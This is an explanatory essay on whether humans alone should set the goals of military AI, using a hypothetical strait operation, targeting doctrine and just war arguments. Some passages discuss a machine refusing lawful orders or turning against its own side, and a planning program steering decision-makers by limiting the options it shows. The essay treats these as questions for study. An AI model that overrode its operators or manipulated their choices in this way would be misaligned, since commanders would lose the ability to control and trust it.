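# Should Humans Alone Set the Goals of Military AI?

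## How a military decision is divided up

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, to propose targets and plans, and in some weapons to find a target and strike it. One proposal, as machines take on more of this work, is that people should still set the goals and leave machines to work out the means and carry them out. Setting goals means deciding what a military action should achieve and what losses and harm are acceptable. It happens at every level, from the political aim of a war down to a single task. The strongest form of the question is whether it is enough for people to set the goals if machines plan, search, aim and fire.

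*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) adopts the philosopher Luciano Floridi's legal definition of AI as an engineered system that produces such things as predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". By this definition, humans already set the goals of military AI. A learning program that steers one missile could qualify, and so could a system that runs a whole campaign after a minister types in one sentence. The proposal that humans alone should set the goals therefore means little until somebody specifies which objectives people must set, and how far down the chain of command.

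### From political aim to single attack

In a hypothetical operation, a government wants merchant ships to keep using a strait. An opponent has ten mobile anti-ship missile launchers on one shore, near a port town. The government orders a force to keep the strait open for 72 hours, without widening the war, by suppressing the launchers (preventing them from firing). This order contains goals at six levels.

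| Level | Who usually sets it | What the action should achieve | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political aim | The government | Merchant ships keep using the strait | No wider war |
| End state | The government and the joint force commander | After 72 hours ships are still passing, and no launcher has closed the strait | The fighting has not spread beyond this coast |
| Commander's intent | The joint force commander | Keep the launchers from firing at ships, and destroy them only where that helps | Spare the port town; do nothing that looks like the start of an invasion |
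| Task | A subordinate commander, for example of the air forces | Suppress ten launchers for 72 hours | The aircraft, munitions and risk to crews that the joint commander has allotted |
| Target | Targeting staff, with a commander's approval | Stop one particular launcher from firing | Whatever limits the staff attach to it, such as no strike while it stands in the town |
| Single attack | A pilot or operator, or a weapon's software | Hit that launcher at this place and moment | The civilian harm that this one strike may do |

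The end state is the set of conditions that must hold when an operation ends for it to count as a success. Commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose and end state, which subordinates follow when their orders no longer fit the situation. Soldiers also distinguish three broader levels of war, the strategic, the operational and the tactical. Military strategy is the highest level. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, places it between the political and military realms, as the plan that connects an end with the ways of reaching it.

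Each row of the table is a means to the row above it and a goal for the row below. The US military builds its planning on this relation between means and ends. The Lightning Press' *JP 5-0, Joint Planning (2017)* reproduces the official definition, in which planning determines how to use military capabilities (the means) to achieve objectives (the ends), while weighing the risks. Suppressing ten launchers is a means for the joint commander but an end for the air commander who receives the task. The claim that people set the goals and machines find the means could therefore be true of very different forces, from one whose people write only the top row to one whose people choose every launcher and leave only the flight path to software.

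US doctrine gives a reason to doubt that the bottom rows are mere detail, and so that people need to keep only the top ones. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, says targets should be "logically and causally tied to objectives at all levels", so that the operation forms a chain of causes and effects from the single engagement up to the strategic aim. A badly chosen tactical strike can do damage along the same chain by killing civilians, supplying the enemy with propaganda or splitting a coalition. In the strait, one missile into a crowded ferry terminal could widen the war, and the force would then have failed strategically because of a tactical choice.

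Command is the authority to decide and give orders, and control is the monitoring and adjusting of their execution. McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, trace the reliance on commander's intent to the 19th century, when armies outgrew their means of communication. Reformers such as the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke trained officers so similarly that they could predict one another's actions without communicating. Suppose the order in the strait names a stretch of coast, but a squadron leader whose radio is jammed finds that the launchers there have gone. The order can't be carried out as written, but its intent is to keep ships moving, so the squadron leader sets a new task, escorting the ships, without asking anyone.

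Humans have thus long delegated lower-level goals to one another. This works because the subordinate shares the commander's training and can fill in what the statement leaves out. McDowell and colleagues, who want far more AI in command posts, warn that attempts to introduce new technology often replace the repetition and group discussion that help staffs understand an order in the same way.

### Three duties under the law of war

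The law of war limits what anyone in this chain may choose. The three duties that matter most here all appear in the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's account of targeting. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) draws on NATO documents, courses and wargames, and interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

- **Distinction**: attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and must tell them apart from civilians and civilian objects.
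- **Proportionality**: a commander may not attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions in attack**: those who plan and carry out an attack must take feasible steps to avoid civilian harm, or at least to minimise it.

Allies can share these duties and still differ over the wording. The United States entered reservations to the definitions of distinction and target in *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine. NATO defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a capability can create a physical or psychological effect, including a change in people's attitudes. The narrower American definition covers only an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary.

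Proportionality ties the law to goal setting more closely than the other duties do, because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and advantage depends on the goal. Destroying a launcher in hour 2 of the 72-hour strait operation protects three days of shipping, while destroying it in hour 71 protects one hour. Even if the harm to the port town is the same, the first strike could be proportionate and the second excessive. A person or program that has the launcher's coordinates but not the operation's time frame cannot do this weighing.

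### The six phases of targeting

Military staff do a lot of work between a commander setting a purpose and a bomb being dropped. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide this work into six phases, which can overlap and repeat. NATO uses much the same phases. The description below is based on the public 2018 edition of the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, which they have since revised.

The cycle opens with the commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent, a phase that an older edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* called "end state and commander's objectives". Working from the guidance of the president and the secretary of defense, the joint force commander states the operation's purpose and end state. The commander also decides which kinds of target come first, what criteria the force must use to identify them, which actions it may take, and whether a subordinate may approve the target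 list, and approves the measures of success. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, where the member states sit, first issues objectives, restrictions and broad sets of permitted targets. Ekelhof describes this guidance as often very broad and vague, so an officer has to make it specific. In the strait, an officer must decide whether attacking a barracks or a radar station outside the port would count as "widening the war".

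The next step, target development and prioritization, turns objectives into a list of targets. Staff study the opponent as a set of connected systems. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a ballistic missile force, with its launchers, resupply vehicles, command links, weather radars, fuel stores, deployment areas and roads. Using the same method, the staff in the strait might propose cutting the coast road or the command link and leaving the launchers alone. They may also ask other agencies to vet the intelligence by checking that each target is what the staff think it is. They must then validate each target by checking that striking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A separate no-strike list names protected places such as hospitals and schools. Ekelhof reports that the system analysis alone can take many months, and that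 intelligence personnel arguably perform 85 to 90 percent of all targeting. If that estimate is roughly right, people who don't operate weapons make most of the choices about targets.

In the capabilities analysis phase, specialists match each target with a means of affecting it, lethal or not. They work out which weapon would produce the desired effect and how many are needed, and they estimate the collateral damage. Software has long helped with both tasks. Ekelhof names the Capability Analysis Tool, for automated weapon matching, and DCiDE, for estimating collateral damage. The Joint Chiefs insist that the decision to strike must not rest solely on a mechanical or numerical process, or on casualty figures alone.

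The next stage is the commander's decision and force assignment. The commander approves, rejects or alters the draft list. Planners then assign aircraft, munitions and sensors, and orders go out to the units. Planners can also influence the goals at this stage. If they cannot reach an objective with the forces they have, they may ask the joint commander to change the objective, the guidance or the priorities.

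Nobody fires until the fifth phase, mission planning and force execution. Units plan in detail and then go through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They also have to check whether a planned target still contributes to the objectives, because the situation will have changed since the staff listed it. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns this phase. Ekelhof thinks this attention is misplaced because other people have already made many of the critical choices by then.

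Combat assessment is the last step in the cycle. Analysts judge what the strike damaged, how the weapon performed, whether it harmed civilians and whether to attack again, and their findings feed back into the commander's objectives. Damage can be hard to judge. A launcher that has been silent for a day may be wrecked, or its crew may be waiting for a bigger ship. Whoever decides which is true is also deciding whether the goal has been met.

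Mobile launchers are hard to fit into this scheme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use mobile ballistic missiles as their example of time-sensitive targets, which staff normally know to exist but cannot yet locate, and which may be gone again within minutes. Only the joint force commander can give a target this status, and in doing so accepts a higher risk. Because time is short, the doctrine calls for doing as much of the coordination and deciding as possible beforehand. In the strait, the commander might therefore set the acceptable risk to the town on the first morning, for a strike that happens on the third night, when a much more junior person checks that the launcher on the screen fits the criteria. A human still decides how much risk to the town is acceptable, but does so without knowing where the launcher will be.

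### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Debates about military AI usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can step in. According to Vestner, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of 2012 similarly distinguishes semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons.

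An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons have existed for decades. The Phalanx gun on warships, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome can search for, track and engage incoming threats in automatic mode. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, notes that forces have so far used such systems mainly against targets that are military by nature, such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and settings.

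People still make some of the decisions when they are out of the loop. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, explains that those who plan the attack do not fix the time and place at which force will fall. Their decision takes effect through sensors and through algorithms that compare the sensor data with target profiles written in advance. In the strait, people would write the profile of a launcher and choose the stretch of coast and the hours, and the weapon would determine when and where to strike within those limits. People would still fill the upper four rows of the table, and the machine would fill most of the lower two. Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how far that is acceptable. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that a state may lawfully use such weapons in many situations, provided that it follows steps like NATO's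 and that humans make the critical decisions about when and how to use them. Article 36 wants a ban on using them against people, but does not think that ban would be enough.

A person in the loop may decide very little. Ekelhof shows this with the example of an F-16 pilot in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Others have chosen the target, checked it, estimated the collateral damage and recommended the weapon. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to within range, releases the bomb when the computer indicates, and probably never sees the compound. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law.

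Ekelhof sets out arguments for and against calling this meaningful human control, the widely used but disputed requirement that human control over force be substantial and not a formality. She then argues that, because control is distributed over many people in many phases, one should ask instead whether the organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. Her example is a mild one, a fixed target with little risk to civilians, and she grants that a pilot hunting targets of opportunity may have a very different part to play. It still seriously weakens the idea that the person who presses the button is the one who makes the decision. But it is less reassuring than it may seem, because control that is spread over the whole cycle can also be lost anywhere in it, including in phases where no weapon is near.

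Decision-support systems belong to those phases. They gather information, nominate targets or propose plans for a person to decide on, but they don't fire weapons. According to Wood and colleagues, armed forces have used them since the 1970s, at first with hand-built decision trees and now with machine learning. McDowell and colleagues sketch an ambitious future version. Officers would give it an objective ("Take control of the enemy asset"), add constraints and adjust the weight of competing aims. It would generate courses of action, which are candidate plans for reaching the goal, and the commander would choose among them. McDowell and colleagues present this as a vision and illustrate it with fictional soldiers' memoirs, including those of a soldier whose job was to check that the machine's plans still matched the mission's intent.

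An AI agent goes further by pursuing a given objective over many steps, which it chooses itself, and by using tools such as databases, sensors or other programs. It might work in a planning office without controlling any weapon, or it might direct several weapons at once, so neither the loop terms nor the word "weapon" fully describes it. An agent given the task in the fourth row of the table, suppressing ten launchers for 72 hours, has to choose between targeting the launchers and the radars that guide them, decide which launcher comes first, and judge whether to wait until a truck has left the town. The agent treats these choices as intermediate steps, although the targeting staff who make them today are setting goals.

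## The arguments for keeping goal setting human, and the objections

People who want to keep machines from setting goals offer both moral and practical reasons. Some ask who has the right to decide what a war is for. Others ask who will answer for the results, or whether a machine can act for a reason. Most of this writing is about weapons that choose whom to attack, and its arguments may be stronger or weaker when applied to a program that proposes objectives to a minister.

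### Who has the right to decide

Just war theory covers when people may go to war and how they may fight. In the 13th-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas named three conditions for a just war: a ruler with the authority to wage it, a just cause, and a right intention, meaning the fighters aim to promote good or avoid evil. These conditions, combined with democratic theory, provide an argument for human goal setting.

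1. Only a legitimate authority with a right intention may decide what a war is for.
2. In a democracy that authority belongs to elected leaders, because the public can vote them out.
3. The public cannot vote out a machine, and a machine has no intentions in Aquinas's sense.
4. Therefore no machine may decide what a war is for.

The political scientist Peter Feaver sums up the democratic part of this argument by saying that elected civilians have "the right to be wrong". The historian Matthew Moten uses the phrase in Texas National Security Review's *Is the Pentagon at War Against America's Presidents*, a set of reviews of a book that criticizes American generals for failing to stand up to civilians. The usual justification for this right, which Ron Krebs discusses in Faculti's *No Right to Be Wrong* (2023), is that civilian leaders answer to the public, whatever their competence. A general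 may know far more about war than the president and still have to carry out a policy that looks foolish, so a machine that forecast better than the president would not gain the right to decide either.

The American "surge" in Iraq shows that civilian leaders' right to be wrong includes the right to ignore experts. In late 2006 President George W. Bush decided to send more troops, although his key military commanders recommended against it. *The Right to Be Right* (Feaver, 2011) uses the decision to test two schools of thought. Professional supremacists think the main wartime danger is that civilians will micromanage and fail to listen to officers, while civilian supremacists want politicians to stay in control. Feaver finds fault with both. Deferring to the commanders would have meant no surge, but strictly following the civilian supremacists might have caused a revolt of the generals that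 destroyed political support for the surge at home. Feaver had worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, so his assessment isn't a detached one.

A leader can also lose the right to be wrong without anybody taking it. *Bargaining with the Military* (Payne, 2023) describes presidents who simply defer to the armed forces as abdicating that right. A minister who adopted whatever objective a program recommended would do the same.

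The obvious objection is that unelected officers already set military goals. In the strait operation, the joint force commander writes the intent and decides how much risk the port town must bear, on authority lent by the government. If a minister can lend authority to an officer and take it back, the objection goes, the minister could do the same with a machine. *Right or Wrong* (Feaver, 2025) describes the central problem of civil–military relations as having armed forces that are strong enough to protect society and obedient enough not to threaten it. The machine looks safer in this one respect, because a planning program has no political ambitions or loyal regiments.

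The reply is that a general does more than obey. An essay from the Hoover Institution on the Iraq war points out that the US Constitution requires military leaders to follow the president's orders, but does not require them to stay silent about poor plans or stay in uniform when they know an action is unwise. A general who resigns gives up a career, and the public notices. Programmers could easily make a machine print objections, but it would lose nothing by objecting, and a minister could ignore it without political damage. A general also faces a court martial for exceeding an order.

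This reply shows that a machine would be a worse delegate than a general in some ways, but not that a machine could never be a delegate. A human officer could review the machine's choices, sign for them and resign over them. But a government cannot delegate the original decision, because then nobody whom voters can remove would have made it. The argument from authority is therefore strong for the political aim and the end state, and weaker for lower-level goals. Voters lose very little control if a program chooses the order in which to suppress ten launchers, under limited authority that a commander can withdraw. They lose more if one of those choices could widen the war.

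The premise about voters also gives no reason to prefer a dictator to a machine, because a dictator's subjects cannot vote out either one. In a dictatorship, the case for a human has to rest on Aquinas's other requirement, right intention, which many dictators also lack.

### Who answers for the result

The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the best-known argument about blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI had full knowledge of the situation and a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime, and uses his answer to argue against using such weapons at all.

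1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
2. Designers and commanders do not control what a truly autonomous weapon chooses, so it is unfair to blame them.
3. It makes no sense to blame the weapon, because nobody can punish it.
4. Therefore it is wrong to use truly autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the opening premise as a matter of respect. He thinks the least we owe an enemy is that someone accepts responsibility for killing him, and that the enemy's family may demand to know who did it and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes without defendants. Himmelreich (2019) finds a similar idea in the work of the just war theorist Michael Walzer, who wrote that there can be no justice in war without "responsible men and women".

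Sparrow then considers whether the designers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible. The designers may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they cannot predict what it will do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The case for blaming the commanding officer seems stronger, because an officer who orders artillery fire remains responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons that existed when he wrote, but he thinks it fails for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence its actions without determining them. We could dock the machine's wages or destroy it, but this would count as punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that moved us as human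 suffering does.

Sparrow argues that such weapons would resemble child soldiers, who are independent enough to be outside their commanders' control but too immature to be blamed. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and nobody doubts that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, and whoever does so is responsible for what follows. If a robot is incompetent in the same way, the officers and politicians who deployed it are to blame.

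Simpson and Müller do think robots would leave a smaller gap, of a kind that engineers know well. A regulator requires a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, and if a flood of a size expected once in 300 years brings it down, the deaths may be nobody's fault. They call the required reliability a tolerance level. For a weapon, the level would set how reliably it must attack only combatants. They accept that some civilians would still die without anyone being to blame, provided the risk to civilians is lower than the risk from an all-human force and as low as is technologically feasible.

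Suppose the port town in the strait has 20,000 people, and an all-human force would be expected to kill ten of them unjustly, a risk of 1 in 2,000 for each resident. If autonomous weapons would reduce that to four deaths, or 1 in 5,000, they meet the first condition. They fail the second if a feasible design change would reduce the deaths to two. Simpson and Müller don't claim to know which figures are realistic, and they call it a deep and difficult question whether robots will lower the risk.

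Other critics look for someone to hold responsible. Schulzke (2013) argues that the chain of command already distributes responsibility among people at different levels, and could do the same for the actions of robots. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. Himmelreich argues that commanders do have control. On his account, roughly, a commander has enough control if, across similar situations, the harm would follow if the commander gave the order and would not follow otherwise. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers whether robots themselves could deserve punishment.

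The blank check is the least convincing of these. A volunteer cannot complain of unfair treatment, which answers part of Sparrow's worry, but agreeing to take the blame for a decision is different from having made it. A bereaved family who asked why the machine fired would learn only who had agreed to take the blame. Records of how the machine reached its decision would help more. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI systems can log the information they considered and the options they rejected, often more objectively than people can, and that such a log is evidence for holding a commander to account, not an excuse.

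In one way, the argument applies more strongly to goals than to single attacks. Simpson and Müller conjecture that engineers and operators lose the control that responsibility requires once a system can choose its own ends. Before that point, the machine may do something like weighing reasons, but people have fixed its ends. Their case doesn't depend on this conjecture. But if the conjecture is right, it supports having humans set the goals, because doing so is what keeps people responsible for the machine's individual strikes.

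Another argument for keeping goal setting human is that testers can't check whether a machine chooses war aims within a tolerable error rate. They can count how often a weapon hits a launcher and how often it hits a bus because someone has already decided that it should hit launchers. There is no such standard for judging a machine's choice of war aim, and a government sets too few war aims to measure an error rate.

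Sparrow's argument is also weaker in another way when applied to goals rather than single attacks. Attacks can be numerous and fast, and can involve many people. A senior commander who lets a machine choose the objective does so once and knowingly, so it would be easy to identify who was negligent. Sparrow could still object that this person is answering for a decision that a machine made.

That complaint still applies when a human signs off on the goal. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into moving icons marked friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is responsible for shooting down a plane that the computer has mislabelled. A minister who chooses a goal based on a program's assessment is in the same position. How fair it is to blame the minister depends on whether the minister had any way to check the assessment.

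### Whether a machine can act for a reason

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two objections to autonomous weapons, both meant to hold even if the technology improved. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the first as premises in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles.
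2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Anyone who has drafted rules of engagement would probably agree. But their argument is weak because it assumes that a machine needs such a code. Danaher replies that programmers can let a machine infer principles from large numbers of sample cases, and that somebody might one day emulate a human brain in silicon. His first reply is stronger now than it was in 2015, because today's language models learn from text rather than a written list of moral rules, and can generate a long discussion of a hard case without anybody having codified the answer. This does not settle whether they can exercise moral judgement.

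Purves and colleagues' second objection applies even if the machine always makes the right decision. In their view, just war theory requires people in combat to act for the right reasons as well as hit the right targets. They give the examples of a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but out of racial hatred, and a sociopath who obeys the rules of war without being moved by any moral consideration. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy. A machine, they argue, is like the sociopath, because acting for a reason involves attitudes that a machine cannot have, such as taking something to count in favour of an action.

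Danaher tests this by comparing a slow soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks a morally inappropriate target 20 percent of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgement and does so 5 percent of the time. Over forty strikes in the strait, the soldier would make eight wrong attacks and the machine two. It would be hard to justify the six additional wrong attacks to the victims' families by saying that the soldier's reasons were better. Purves and colleagues partly concede this. They say that their objection always counts against the machine but that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh it.

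Their second objection applies better to setting goals than to carrying out strikes. Aquinas makes right intention a condition on the decision to wage war. A missile that tracks a launcher is carrying out a person's intention, and that person's reasons can be good or bad. If a machine chose the aim of the operation and nobody had reasons for it, the condition would have nothing to apply to.

Immanuel Kant's philosophy leads to a similar thought. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that rational nature differs from the rest of nature by setting itself an end. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he made the capacity to set ends the mark of humanity, as opposed to animality. On this view, working out the means to someone else's end is a lesser achievement, and a machine that lists "destroy the fuel depot" as its next objective hasn't set an end any more than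 a thermostat has. *Autonomised harming*, a paper on self-driving cars and weapons, makes the same distinction between the autonomy of machines and autonomy in the broadly Kantian sense, which is acting out of respect for one's moral duties.

Neither position excludes every possible machine. Kant's test is rationality, not biology, and he was careful to write of rational beings in general. Purves and colleagues do claim to exclude machines in principle, writing that if they are correct, their claims "hold in every possible world where there are minds and morality". But as Danaher says, those claims depend on deeply uncertain views about minds and morals, and claims about what AI can never do have a poor record.

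Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. He thinks both Sparrow and Purves et al. rely on the incoherent idea of a machine that makes real decisions without being responsible for them.

So these arguments count against today's machines but don't rule out future ones. A machine that passed Kant's test would raise a different problem, because Kant held that we may never treat a rational being merely as a means. Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He writes that if machines could suffer and deserve blame, they would have become our soldiers, and we should mourn their deaths as we do human ones. An army would then have little reason to prefer them to humans. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow returned to what is wrong with autonomous weapons. The debate over these weapons also includes an argument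 from the dignity of the people killed, but that argument concerns decisions to kill more than decisions about aims.

### Ends that change with the means

The proposal that humans set the goals and machines find the means assumes that goals can be chosen separately from means. The American philosopher John Dewey disagreed. He held that people discover what they want partly by learning what it takes to get it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he retold Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down a house whenever they want pork. Their mistake is to value the pork without considering what they destroy to get it.

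The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz made a similar point about war. In *On War* (1832), he argued that the political aim has to adapt to the means, which can change it radically, and that the government should give it up once the effort exceeds the aim's value. So although the book is famous for the claim that war continues policy by other means, he did not neatly divide the work between politicians who set ends and soldiers who supply means.

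Suppose that in hour 20 of the strait example, the opponent drives six of the ten launchers into the port town. The planning program estimates that striking the town would give a 90 percent chance of keeping the strait open and kill 40 civilians, while escorting ships at night would give a 60 percent chance and kill two. The government never decided whether a 30-point increase in the chance of keeping the strait open is worth 38 more civilian deaths, because nobody faced that choice in hour 0. The machine would decide that question by default if it kept pursuing the goal as written, and it would be revising the goal if it switched to escorts.

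This defeats the idea that people can set a goal once and walk away, but not the idea that they should have the last word on it. Clausewitz himself concluded that policy should run through the whole conduct of a war. For military AI, that means a human must be able to reopen the goal when the sacrifices it requires change, and must hear about the change in time. *Who Holds the Reins*, an opinion essay from Stanford FSI, takes a similar view. It argues that people must hold on to the "why" as well as the end state, because the process can deviate and produce an end state nobody wanted, though it grants that keeping human thought only for the end state might seem sufficient. It adds that a system can steer people without their noticing if it controls the number and kind of options they see. In the strait, a program that never listed the escorts would have made the decision for the government.

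Keeping goal setting human therefore takes continuing work. It also sacrifices some of the speed the force bought the machine for, because the machine has to pause each time it needs a human decision.

### A machine might judge better

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could behave better in battle than soldiers do. In Schieman's summary, robots would not feel anger, fear or frustration, could carry better sensors, could be more cautious about collateral harm, and would escape some human biases. Arkin asks only that they do better than the average soldier. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* defends this standard by citing a 2006 US Army survey from Iraq, in which troops admitted to war crimes or said they had seen crimes that went unreported. The survey is evidence that soldiers behave badly, but it did not examine how machines would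 behave or how leaders choose the aims.

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), defends letting machines administer, enforce and even formulate law. MacIntosh writes elsewhere that people are partial, weak-willed and unable to work out fully what follows from their own principles, whereas robots could be "unbiased engines of legal purpose".

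Leaders have started wars out of vanity and misjudgement, and a machine that foresaw the consequences better could save many lives. The right to be wrong looks much less attractive to people in the port town. Voters grant their government that right, but its mistakes mostly kill foreigners, who have no vote. This is a serious objection to the argument from authority, and there is no complete answer to it.

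Part of an answer is that foreseeing consequences and weighing them are different tasks. Even if the program's estimates for the strait were perfect, someone would still have to decide whether 30 percentage points are worth 38 lives. That depends on how much a civilian life counts against a shipping lane. If the machine decides, it uses weights that came from its designers or its training, and the residents of the port town didn't choose the designers either. If machines do have better foresight, which experiments with wargames have begun to test, that is a strong reason to let them advise on goals but a weaker reason to let them decide.

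### Criminal goals, and whether a machine should refuse

Reserving goals for humans does not protect against humans with criminal goals, and it could even make matters worse. A leader who wants a massacre needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, warn the victims or tell the press. In March 1968, as American soldiers were killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of civilians and got the civilians out. Machines that pursued any goal a human gave them would remove the need for people who might resist.

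Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and one could ask the same of machines. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical "Thompson drone" that is more than a tool because it may choose between local goals, such as the task it has just received, and global ones. The question also arises outside the military. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a nurse who refuses a chief physician's order to medicate an unwilling patient, and raises the question of whether it would matter if the nurse were a robot.

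A machine that refuses orders on moral grounds has to make moral judgements, which Purves and colleagues say it cannot do. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* accepts that any machine that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make them, and says that people have barely started on the questions this raises. An enemy who learned what makes the machine refuse could also trigger a refusal, for example by painting red crosses on launchers. Civilian control suffers too if software can veto a lawful order that it has misread. Moten asks whether the world would really be better if generals said no more often, and the same question applies to machines.

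Whether a machine that refuses an order is setting its own goals depends largely on what it does next. If a drone declines to fire on the ferry terminal and reports the order to a second officer, it has blocked one action, but people still decide the aim of the operation. If it then defends the terminal against its own side, it has adopted a goal of its own. Thompson did something close to this, and people rightly honour him for it, but few would want a fleet of armed machines to have the same discretion. Humans can still set the goals if machines refuse only orders that people have defined in advance as unlawful.

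But the government that gives the orders also buys the machines. A government planning a massacre would have the machines' ability to refuse orders removed, or would never ask for it. Human soldiers have consciences whether or not the government wants them to, but a machine refuses only what someone with access to its software has allowed it to refuse.

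## Which functions to keep: four ways of drawing the line

Someone who accepts that only humans should decide what a war is for still has to say which other functions humans should keep. Analysts, ethicists, humanitarian organisations and engineers have proposed different answers, and each would produce a different force in the strait.

### Human command, machine control

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a research institute in Washington, has worked out in some detail how people could set the goals while machines handled execution. In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) propose that the US military replace a small share of its large, expensive ships, aircraft and formations with many cheaper units that can combine and recombine during an operation, to give an enemy more problems than it can deal with in time. A human staff could not assess every possible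 combination, so the plan relies on human command and machine control. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the study.

The commander first enters a task, including its priority, timing, location and risk tolerance, and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The control system identifies the units it can communicate with, and the commander decides which of them it may use. The system then collects those units' positions and capabilities, simulates possible operations, and proposes one or more courses of action. The commander checks these against the strategy and picks one, or changes the task and runs the system again. The units then operate autonomously. Clark and colleagues compare the method to a ride-hailing app. They say that a system that decided which tasks to do, wrote its own orders and approved its own plan would go beyond their proposal.

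In the strait, the joint force commander would enter the task of suppressing ten launchers for 72 hours, with a low tolerance for harm to the port town. The system might propose using cheap drones to tempt the launcher crews into switching on their radars, then firing missiles from unmanned boats. Once the commander agreed, software would decide which launcher to strike first and when.

The main weakness is that the commander may approve a plan nobody can check. Clark and colleagues see an advantage in plans that no human staff would think of, because the enemy won't expect them either. But they admit that such plans are hard to trust, and that people can't easily trace a machine-learning model's predictions back to its data. They therefore want the system to produce explanations, such as a diagram of the planned movements. A diagram would show the commander where the boats will go, but not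 why the program rated the danger to the town as low.

CSBA ran three wargames, partly to test whether commanders could come to trust the machine's plans. It assumed that the control system was possible, used a simplified stand-in for it, and scripted the enemy's moves, so the games are weak evidence about whether a commander should trust a real system.

The human in command might also be junior. If jamming split the force, the system would divide it into cells, each under its own commander. Clark and colleagues expect the system to let "very junior leaders with minimal staff" run these cells. A lieutenant cut off from headquarters might then decide how much risk the port town should bear.

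### Fixing the trade-offs at the design stage

The commander in CSBA's scheme can ask for a low risk to civilians, but somebody has to turn "low" into a number. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, thinks human judgement matters most in setting that number. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that a last-minute human override is least reliable in the situations where people most want one, because operators under fire are short of time and information.

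In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers who spot one have only weak clues to go on, such as how it moves and whether it is near a known threat. If the clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, Santoro says, engineers can in principle build them into a model; otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. In either case, someone has to balance the risk of missing a real threat against the risk of attacking an innocent driver. He wants people to settle that balance beforehand, through doctrine, rules of engagement and the design of the system. During the battle, operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong rather than second-guess each target.

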